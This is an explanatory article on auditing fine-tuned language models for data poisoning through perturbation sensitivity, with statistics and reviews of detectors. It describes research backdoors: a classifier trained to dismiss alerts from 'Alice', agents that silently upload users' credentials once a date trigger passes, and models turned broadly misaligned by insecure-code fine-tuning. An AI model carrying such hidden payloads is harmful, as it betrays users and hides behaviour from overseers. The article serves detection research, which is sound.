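# Perturbation sensitivity as evidence of data poisoning in fine-tuned language models

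## What would it mean for fragile answers to be evidence of poisoning?

Data poisoning is putting chosen examples into a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. For language models, much of the worry concerns fine-tuning, a second, shorter round of training in which a developer uses a smaller set of examples to adapt an existing model (the base model) to a job. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes the usual form of fine-tuning, in which each example pairs an instruction with a response, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it responds to instructions as the examples do. Anyone who can slip examples into the set can therefore influence how the model responds.

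Suppose an auditor receives a finished model and suspects that someone poisoned its training data. One simple test is to ask the model a question, make a small change to the wording that should not change the right answer, and ask again. Such a change is called a perturbation, and could be a typo, a paraphrase or an added neutral word. A model is fragile if its answers change a lot under perturbation. A remark that the user disagrees, or a request to be harmless, is instead a contextual cue. It carries meaning, so a sensible model may well respond to it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites defences going back to 2019 that perturb an input and check whether the prediction changes. But poisoning is only one of many possible causes of fragility.

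### The alert classifier that ignored Alice

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) gives a small example of data poisoning, in which a security team uses a language model to classify alerts about suspicious processes as malicious or benign. Each synthetic alert has a user name, a line of text and a label. The clean dataset held 1,000 alerts, 850 of them benign. For the poisoned version, Karlsen and Eilertsen added 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice, all labelled benign, and held back another 100 like them for testing. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each once on the clean data and once on the poisoned data.

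| Model state | Llama: ordinary alerts classified correctly | Llama: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen: ordinary alerts classified correctly | Qwen: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned model only with the untuned one would see a huge improvement and install it. The model has what researchers call a backdoor, which is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. The signal, here the name Alice, is the trigger, and the planted behaviour, here dismissing a real threat, is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the payload appears, here 100%.

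The experiment is weaker proof of a hidden rule about Alice than it looks. About 85% of the clean alerts are benign, so a classifier that called every alert benign would score about 85%. The two poisoned models both score 82.7%, which is exactly 100 minus the untuned Qwen's 17.3%. These scores would result if the untuned Qwen had called everything malicious and both poisoned models had called everything benign. A separate score for malicious alerts from other users would settle whether this happened, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't give one. A perturbation would also settle it, because changing "Alice" to "Bob" in a malicious alert should change the verdict of a model with a backdoor but not that of a model that calls everything benign.

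### Three kinds of poisoning

Using a name in an alert as the trigger is one way to confine bad behaviour to a small subset of possible inputs. There are other ways, and a test built on small rewordings might work for only some of them.

The best-studied kind of poisoning is the backdoor with a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears. The trigger can be a stray word, such as "pls", which Hughes and colleagues use in some of their benchmark's roughly 800 backdoored models. It can also be a style, such as Gen-Z slang, or an ordinary fact about the setting. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that run commands on a user's machine) to answer normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents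 ran the requested command along with another that uploaded the user's credentials. The payload appeared on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the agents' replies never mentioned it.

A bias tied to one task or subject needs no inserted signal. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones from a further task. In one configuration, asking for a short verse is enough to make the model include an animal the attacker chose. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person. They classify this as a backdoor with the person as the trigger, though the boundary between such biases and backdoors is partly a matter of taste. The distinction matters to an auditor who plans to perturb inputs, because deleting an inserted signal such as "pls"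 leaves the question intact, while removing the task or subject changes what is being asked.

This kind of bias can also arise without an attacker, so finding it in an audit is not evidence of intent. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) simulated a company that wants a balanced editor of news articles but curates its training data badly. To represent the skewed articles, they used questions about Joe Biden, answered as a Fox News personality might answer them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, among others, picked up significant political bias.

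Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour broadly, beyond the task in the poisoned data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found disturbing behaviour on questions unrelated to code. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training data was secure code, or insecure code with an educational framing.

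Some compromised models involve no poisoned data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. Lazarus, a technique from Microsoft researchers, requires no training. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough to plant a backdoor, and that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. A behavioural test might detect such an edit, but it could not show whether the training data was to blame.

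### How little poison it takes

Poisoning seems to require only a small share of the training data, so an auditor may not be able to count on it causing broad damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then random text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

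Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. As they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, attack success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

The figure of 250 is not universal. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, notes in its account that gibberish is an easy payload and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a more complex behaviour. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 were 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Simpler tasks may need far fewer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026)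 describes a sweep from 0 to 50 poisoned examples in which the backdoor took hold with fewer examples in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1.5 billion. The larger model's accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%. Bowen and colleagues likewise found larger models more susceptible in most of the eight model families they tried, with Gemma 2 as the exception. Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from the first round of training survives all the later rounds.

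Clean data can even help the attacker. In the SilentCall runs, the backdoor mostly stayed inactive on ordinary requests as long as poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones. When they did, it usually began to fire without its trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user named Michael. A second model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that the clean lists provide the contrast that lets training link German to the name.

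### Why the auditor may have only the model

That result also suggests that reading the training data may not settle the suspicion. No list contained a German word, and the poisoned lists had no effect when Clarke and colleagues tested them by themselves.

An auditor can always put questions to a model, but often has no training data to read. Developers publish fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) in public repositories, and Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who adopt them because of their benchmark scores. Their poisoned version of Qwen3-8B matched the base model's average score on 18 benchmarks. A company may also outsource its fine-tuning and get back only the weights. Hughes and colleagues point out that even an auditor inside the laboratory may find that the attacker has deleted the poisoned examples, and they argue that the auditor cannot count on having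 a trustworthy clean version of the model. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post of November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on someone else's machine.

### The claim as a comparison of likelihoods

Say that the auditor perturbs a few hundred questions, measures how far the answers move, and calls the model fragile if the movement exceeds some threshold. The result is evidence of poisoning only if it is more common among poisoned models than among comparable clean ones. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

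LR = P(fragile | poisoned) / P(fragile | clean)

The auditor multiplies the odds of poisoning before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. If, hypothetically, 60% of poisoned models and 20% of clean ones are fragile, the ratio is 3 and a fragile result triples the odds. The resulting probability of poisoning also depends on how common poisoned models were to begin with. With the same numbers, the ratio for a steady result is 40% over 80%, or 0.5, so a steady result halves the odds. If 60% of clean models were fragile too, the ratio would be 1 and the auditor would learn nothing from the test. If poisoning tended to make models more rigid, the ratio would fall below 1 and a fragile result would be evidence against poisoning.

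Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "comparable" model for the denominator. Fine-tuning changes a model whether or not the data is poisoned, so the comparison should be with a matched clean control rather than an untouched base model. A matched clean control is fine-tuned in the same way on the same data, minus the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in their benchmark, and Pallakonda and colleagues did the same. Pallakonda's poisoned 8B models lost 6 to 8 points on a test of tool use, which could have been mistaken for a symptom of poisoning, but the clean control lost about as much. In the Alice experiment, the clean Qwen already dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so at most 29 points of the final 100% came from the poison.

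Models with a dormant trigger, a slanted view of one politician or a changed character could also differ in how likely they are to look fragile, so each kind of poisoning needs its own numerator and therefore its own ratio.

Published detectors differ in what they detect and in the access they need. Model-level detection tests whether a model is compromised, which is what an auditor needs to know. Input-level detection tests whether a particular input contains a trigger, which suits someone who already runs the model and wants to block bad requests. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights and internal activity. Rewording questions requires only black-box access, but that term covers a range. Sun and colleagues call their audit black-box, yet it uses the probabilities of the five most likely next words or word pieces,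 which a plain chat window does not show.

For a model-level test, the false positive rate is the share of clean models that the test wrongly flags, and it is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Some papers use the same term for other quantities. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), an input-level study of text classifiers, it is the share of benign inputs that a detector rejects. In *SilentCall*, it is the share of legitimate commands that the runtime monitor flags, which is 1.73%. Neither rate measures how often a test would wrongly flag a clean model. Measuring that requires a set of clean models, which is usually small. Sun and colleagues audited 108 poisoned Llama models and 30 clean models in their main sets. With 30 clean models, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 3.3%.

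The other common score is the AUROC, the chance that a test scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a test with a good AUROC can still have a poor false positive rate at the threshold the auditor uses. The "cases" may also be inputs rather than models, and a detector that reliably picks out messages containing "Alice" may not help an auditor who doesn't know to try that name.

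## How is sensitivity to small input changes measured?

To decide whether a model is fragile, an auditor first needs a number for how far its answers move. A natural choice is the average distance between the answers to a question and the answers to a slightly altered version of it:

S(M) = E[d(M(x), M(x′))]

Here M is the model, x is a question, and x′ is the same question after a perturbation. M(x) is the probability distribution over the model's possible answers to x, d is the distance between two such distributions, and E is the average over all the questions and perturbations in the test. S is 0 if no perturbation changes the distribution of answers.

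The formula does not specify the questions, the perturbations, the distance measure or the number of answers to sample, so the auditor has to choose them.

### Choosing questions and perturbations

Multiple-choice and classification questions are the easiest to use, because a changed answer is obvious. For the perturbations, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, offer a menu of four families:

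- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces and split or merged words
- padding, which adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at either end
- paraphrases
- augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase

Much of the last family consists of contextual cues, which an auditor looking for fragility should leave out. Other researchers change only the format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes FormatSpread, a method that varies separators, capital letters and spacing.

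Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that typos are more likely than paraphrases to change a model's output.

The auditor also has to check that the perturbations are harmless. Romanou and colleagues call a perturbation harmless if it neither changes the correct answer nor removes information needed to find it. They had a language model judge 100 samples for each pairing of benchmark and perturbation, and had three experts label some of the riskier ones. The perturbation preserved all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

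*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a check for whether perturbations contain hints. For each statistics question, 26 models gave 30 answers to the original and 30 to the perturbed version. Hints would have led to more correct answers on the perturbed versions, but the differences centred on zero. This rules out a systematic effect in one direction, though individual perturbations could still help or mislead.

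### Choosing a distance

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, give an example that shows how much depends on d. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" They then asked it with "R.A." instead of "RA". After 168,700 answers to each version, the model had said yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% of the time with them. (In one place they give the second version as ending "Was he a great man?", which would be a larger change than two dots.)

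If d compares only the most likely answers, the distance is zero, because both are yes. If d compares one random answer to each version, the answers disagree 16.8% of the time. If d compares the probabilities, they differ by 7.8 percentage points. d can also be the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and measures how far each is from that average. On its usual scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the Fisher answers are about 0.014 apart.

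Counting changed answers, or label flips, requires only black-box access, but flip rates from different papers may not be comparable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures output consistency as the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer across five prompt templates. If four of those templates each independently flipped 5% of the answers given under the fifth, about 19% of questions would count as inconsistent.

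The divergence between next-token distributions detects shifts too small to change a label, but the auditor needs the model's token probabilities to compute it. It is also less informative for long answers, where the first token may be a poor predictor of the rest.

Researchers often compare free-text answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the answers have similar meanings. Comparing the exact text works badly because models can word the same answer in many ways. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) divided the number of different texts each of two models produced by the number of runs. At a common randomness setting, the result was 0.987 for both models even when the prompt stayed the same, so rewording the prompt could hardly raise it.

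Many benchmark studies track correct answers instead. Romanou and colleagues record Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, then split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others. V_prompt is the average variance within a question as its wording changes. Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score is V_prompt as a share of the total. The score misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which an auditor might care about. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so some of V_prompt may come from variation that would have occurred without rewording. They therefore treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

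### Why the same question gets different answers

Most language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.6% of the variance in originality scores and 33.7% of the variance in fluency scores to repeated sampling. The choice of prompt accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in fluency, so an auditor comparing fluency across prompts with one answer per prompt would have measured mostly noise.

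A model often gives different responses to the same prompt at temperature 0, even though it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a large Qwen model 1,000 identical requests for information about Richard Feynman at temperature 0, which produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

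The main cause is how busy the server is, because it processes requests in batches and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. A model whose token probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1 will therefore vary less between runs than other models. Fine-tuning can change these probabilities, so the auditor should measure run-to-run variation separately for each model.

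Repeating both versions of each question is also important. When Llama answers the Fisher question twice without the dots, its answers disagree 22.6% of the time. Answers to the two different wordings disagree only 16.8% of the time, so subtracting the 22.6% would give a negative sensitivity. With the dots, repeated answers disagree 9.9% of the time. The average of the two repeat rates is 16.2%, and subtracting it from 16.8% leaves about 0.6 points for the effect of the dots. For any yes-or-no question, this difference equals (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of yes under the two wordings. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the wording does not change the probability of yes.

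### A test for whether the answers moved

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turned this comparison into a formal test that works on free text. The null hypothesis is that the original and perturbed prompts produce the same distribution of answers. The test has five steps:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one.
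2. Embed every answer and compute the similarity of each pair of answers to the original prompt. These scores form the null distribution, P0, which captures ordinary variation.
3. Compute the similarity of each original answer to each perturbed answer. These scores form the alternative distribution, P1.
4. Measure the distance between P0 and P1, by default with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the effect size, ω.
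5. Pool all 2k answers, divide them at random into two groups of k, and recompute ω. Do this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

If the perturbation had no effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are interchangeable, so the real ω should be typical of the values computed after shuffling the labels. A small p-value means the real ω is unusual among those values.

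This reasoning requires the answers to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Collecting all the original answers at a quiet time and all the perturbed ones at a busy time could break that assumption, so mixing the requests is safer. Rauba and colleagues also assume that the embedding model is stable, always gives the same text the same embedding, and tracks human judgements of similarity. The test can't detect a change that the embeddings miss. For instance, ω might hardly change if a payload altered one digit in a long answer.

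In their first experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The four non-medical roles, such as comedian or child, did so in five of eight cases across the two models. They report no such pattern in smaller models, but it is clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where no medical role significantly changed the answers and three of the four non-medical roles did. These roles are contextual cues, so the experiment shows that the test can detect the effect of a meaningful instruction, which is different from measuring fragility.

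ω is hard to interpret without its p-value. For GPT-4, the doctor role gave an ω of 0.22 that was not significant. Two finite samples will almost always differ somewhat, so an ω well above zero may be only noise.

Another experiment came closer to an audit. Rauba and colleagues changed details in patient descriptions that should affect the medical advice, such as cholesterol level, and details that should not, such as the patient's name. On their conference poster, they report that the AUROC for telling relevant changes from irrelevant ones was 0.65 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for Phi-3-mini and 0.43 for a small model called MagicPrompt. At a threshold that flagged 5% of irrelevant changes, the test caught 23% of relevant ones for Mistral, the best result among eight models. The experiment can't show whether the test missed real changes in the advice or the models gave the same advice whatever the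 cholesterol level.

The test can also compare different models on the same prompt. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M differed significantly from GPT-4's, but answers from GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, did not (p = 0.10). GPT-2 and GPT-4 are very unlikely to give the same medical advice, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that two sets of answers match.

### Excess sensitivity

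Even a well-measured S doesn't show what fine-tuning did, because the base model may have been just as fragile. Write R(M) for the run-to-run variation of model M, F for the fine-tuned model and B for the reference model, which is either the base model or a matched clean control. The excess sensitivity of F is then:

Excess = [S(F) − R(F)] − [S(B) − R(B)]

Suppose that an auditor paraphrases 500 multiple-choice questions and gets these results, with the base model as the reference (the numbers are invented):

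| | Labels flipped by paraphrase | Labels flipped by repetition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 11% | 3% | 8 points |
| Base model | 6% | 2% | 4 points |

The excess is 4 points. If each of the four rates comes from an independent sample of 500, the standard error of the excess is:

√[(0.11 × 0.89 + 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 500] ≈ 0.020

The standard error is 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to about 8. With 250 questions it would have included zero, and with 2,000 it would have run from about 2 to 6. In practice the auditor would put the same questions to both models, compute an excess for each question and base the interval on the spread of those values. If answers to the same questions tend to flip in both models, the interval will usually be narrower. Testing five paraphrases of each of 100 questions gives a less precise estimate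 than testing one paraphrase of each of 500, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to flip together.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The 4 points also include any effect of ordinary fine-tuning. If a matched clean control showed a difference of 7 points, the excess over that control would be only 1 point, leaving little to attribute to poisoning.

### How the auditor's choices change the verdict

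A model can look steady under one type of perturbation and fragile under another, so an auditor comparing two models can reach opposite conclusions depending on which type they use. In the *Brittlebench* results, padding lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 16.5 points for Qwen-8B, while paraphrasing lowered it by 5.7 points for GPT-5 and only 0.6 points for Qwen-8B.

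The choice of distance can matter as much. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with different distances, the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave significant shifts for two of the eight roles. Energy distance, which subtracts the variation within each set of answers much as the Fisher calculation does, gave significant shifts for all eight. Changing the embedding model had a similar effect, with three significant roles under OpenAI's ada-002 and eight under each of three alternatives. The ranking of the roles is fairly consistent across distances, but which roles show significant shifts is not, although Rauba and colleagues describe the significance results as fairly consistent.

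Some apparent fragility comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 the same science questions in 12 prompt templates. When they scored it by the probability it assigned to each answer option, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.28. When a language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. Even so, some individual answers changed. Human annotators checked 50 of these questions, and for 14% of them at least one template changed whether Gemma's answer was correct. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, which is a good reason for an auditor to count how many answers switch between correct and incorrect.

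Measured sensitivity also depends on prompt length and the choice of questions. In the role experiment, several roles produced a significant shift with shorter prompts, but none did once the prompt reached 800 tokens. A model's answer will flip more easily when two answers are about equally probable than when one is much more likely. If the poison affects only one subject, a test with no questions on that subject may miss it.

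The auditor should make all these choices before seeing any results. Someone who tries ten independent tests at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

### What a small p-value means

A p-value from the Rauba test is the probability of an effect at least as large as the observed one if the change in wording made no difference. The null hypothesis is about the wording, not where the model came from, so the test can also reject it for clean models. In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, an earlier version of the work, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) found that between 5% and 45% of harmless paraphrases gave p < 0.05, depending on which of nine ordinary models they tested.

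The p-value also depends on how many answers the auditor collects, even if the model's sensitivity stays the same. With 30 answers to each version of the Fisher question, a gap of 7.8 points is about one standard error and would usually go unnoticed. With 1,000 answers to each, the same gap is about six standard errors and the p-value is close to zero.

Acharyya and colleagues propose a less demanding null hypothesis. They collect answers to a set of harmless rewordings and estimate the probability of yes for each. A new wording counts as different only if its probability differs from every one of these estimates by more than a chosen margin. Their analysis covers only yes-or-no answers. For a fixed number of answers per wording, adding rewordings makes real differences harder to detect, because one of the noisy estimates may fall near the new wording's probability by chance. An auditor could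 use this approach to test whether a suspicious phrase changes a model's answers more than harmless rewordings do, but the result would still concern the phrase and not the model's training data.

A small p-value for the excess has the same limitation. In the worked example, the p-value is just under 0.05, which is modest evidence that the fine-tuned model is more sensitive than its base. To calculate a likelihood ratio for poisoning, the auditor would need to know how often clean and poisoned fine-tuned models reach an excess of 4 points.

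## Why might poisoning make a model fragile in one place and rigid in another?

A model with a backdoor that works every time may still show no excess sensitivity. The result depends on whether the auditor's small changes add the trigger to an ordinary prompt, alter an ordinary prompt without adding the trigger, or alter a prompt that already contains it.

### A toy backdoor

Imagine a classifier that gives each prompt a score and turns the score into the probability of the payload with the logistic function:

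P = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An ordinary prompt scores −2. A neutral word changes the score by at most 0.5, while the trigger raises it by 8.

| Prompt | Score | Probability of the payload | Range after adding a neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2 | 11.9% | 7.6% to 18.2% |
| With the trigger | 6 | 99.75% | 99.59% to 99.85% |

The neutral word moves the score equally far in both rows, but the probability varies by 10.7 points in an ordinary prompt and by only 0.26 points in a triggered one, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. The trigger moves the probability by 88 points. So the model is extremely sensitive to the trigger, responds normally to other words when the trigger is absent, and barely responds to them when it is present.

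A clean model that also gave the ordinary prompt a score of −2 would have the same range of 7.6% to 18.2%, so an auditor who perturbed only ordinary prompts would measure no excess sensitivity. Counting label flips would be even less informative, because the neutral word never changes which answer is more likely.

Training on clean and triggered versions of the same prompt pushes a model towards this pattern. The score is b + w for the clean version and b + w + v for the triggered one, where b is a baseline, w comes from the ordinary words and v from the trigger. The clean example pushes the score down and the triggered example pushes it up. Changing b or w reduces the loss on one example but increases it on the other, so training has to raise v. Training continues to push v up after the backdoor works, because the loss on the triggered example, −ln P, keeps shrinking, from 0.127 at a score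 of 2 to 0.0025 at a score of 6. With too few clean examples, raising b becomes an easy way to reduce the loss, which may be why the SilentCall backdoor began to fire without its trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones.

Some evidence suggests that real classifiers become this confident. *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks which succeed often with little poisoned data usually leave the model with statistically higher confidence on poisoned inputs. The toy model's other assumption, that the trigger doesn't change the response to neutral words, is less secure. In a real network the effects of different words don't simply add up, and fine-tuning on poisoned data could also change the response to ordinary wording.

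### Searching image classifiers for a shortcut

If a trigger can carry any image into one class, then a small change should be enough to reach that class from anywhere. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test of whole models. For each class, the method searches for the smallest patch that sends images from all the other classes there. It minimises:

loss(target class, model's prediction for the patched image) + λ|m|

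Here m is a mask that records how much of each pixel the patch overwrites, |m| is the patch's total size, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that the patch worked on more than 99% of clean images. They then compared patch sizes across classes:

anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a patch size from the median. If a class has an unusually small patch and an index above 2, the method reports a backdoor.

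The researchers tested it on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, with triggers covering about 1% or 7% of the image. All six had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. Clean controls make this better evidence than most detection studies offer, but there were only five distinct clean models, since two of the backdoored models had the same clean counterpart. A test that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still pass all five about 5% of the time.

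In a model that recognised 1,283 faces, the method also flagged 23 classes that nobody had poisoned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the same problem, in which a reconstructed patch almost always worked for a class that was never a target. The patch for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane, so the search had found a meaningful change. According to the paper, the search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find.

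In the backdoored models, the search often found a different patch from the attacker's. For one face recogniser, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed one had a total size of about 311 and sat in a different part of the image. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argued more generally that there is "no such thing as a secret backdoor". They showed that someone with neither the trigger nor the training data could construct several working alternative triggers through a human-in-the-loop procedure. In their user study, people could easily tell that existing poisoned classifiers had backdoors.

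"Broken" here means vulnerable to a directed search, and a broken model can still be steady under random changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions. If the score is a linear function of the pixels, a random change typically moves it about 1/√3,072, or one fifty-fifth, as far as the most effective change of the same size. An auditor's typos and neutral words are closer to random changes, so the result from Sun, Agarwal and Kolter gives little reason to expect high perturbation sensitivity.

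### From image classes to open-ended text

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes to try, and a language model that writes free text has none. The payload may not even be a particular text. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, study backdoors that make a model comply with whatever harmful request accompanies the trigger, so the triggered answers have little in common. They point out that searching for one change that produces one target does not suit such an attack. Words are also discrete, while pixel values can change gradually, so searching for unknown triggers in text needs other methods.

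The confidence in the toy example does carry over when the payload is a fixed text. Poisoned training examples raise the probability of every token in the payload. If each of 20 payload tokens has a probability of 99.75% given the ones before it, the whole payload has a probability of 95%. In ordinary writing, if the most likely token had a probability of 70% at each step, the sequence of those 20 tokens would have a probability of only 0.08%.

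### When steadiness is the warning sign

Several tests therefore treat an unusually steady answer as a sign of a trigger. STRIP, a defence from 2019, perturbs an input repeatedly and flags it if the output barely changes. *BBCaL* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used STRIP as a baseline against nine attacks on image classifiers. STRIP's average AUROC for separating triggered images from clean ones was 0.75, 0.69 and 0.66 on three datasets. It worked well against a fixed patch on small photographs (0.98) but was no better than guessing against WaNet (0.46), an attack that tailors the trigger to each image.

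The results are worse on language models. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP on Llama-2-7B with four kinds of trigger in *DualSentinel*. It flagged about 98% of triggered prompts, but also about 71% of clean ones from the instruction dataset Alpaca, so the likelihood ratio for a flagged prompt is only about 1.4. A capable language model gives much the same answer to a clean prompt after a small change, so a steady answer hardly distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones.

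RAP, from 2021, applies the same idea to text classifiers. It perturbs inputs to expose differences in robustness between clean and triggered ones, and it requires white-box access. *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) argues that most defences that perturb the input, including RAP and a text version of STRIP, have limited effect against newer triggers that read naturally.

Their alternative is to perturb the model. They plant a backdoor of their own, make many randomly altered copies of the model, and record how far each copy's prediction for an input moves:

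change = |P(original model) − P(altered copy)|

A detector trained on these changes can recognise triggered inputs because their predictions move less than those of clean inputs. With classifiers based on BERT, an earlier language model, it caught at least 89% of inputs with character, word or sentence triggers on three datasets. When the trigger was a writing style, it caught about 70% on one dataset and 76% on another. This suggests that the rigidity is real and extends beyond changes to the input, though style triggers produce a weaker signal.

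### When the perturbation destroys the trigger

Triggered answers stay steady only if the trigger still works after the perturbation. The triggered prompt is the most rigid one in the toy model, but it becomes the most fragile if a change disables the trigger. The score then falls from 6 to −2, and the probability of the payload falls from 99.75% to 12%.

Hu and colleagues built BBCaL around both possibilities. They add increasing amounts of random noise to an image, typically in seven steps, and record the step at which the predicted label first changes:

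flip position = the smallest j for which label(image with noise j) ≠ label(image with noise 1)

BBCaL flags images for which the model's prediction flips unusually early or unusually late as noise increases. Clean images tend to flip somewhere in between. Images with a fixed trigger flip very late because the trigger still works on a noisy image, while those with a tailored trigger flip very early because even slight noise breaks the match between trigger and image.

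Across nine attacks, BBCaL's average AUROC was 0.91 on small photographs and 0.84 on both traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For WaNet on the small photographs, it was 0.95. Even on the small photographs, about one in five flagged images was harmless on average. These tests used only images, but *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* later used BBCaL as a baseline for language-model classifiers.

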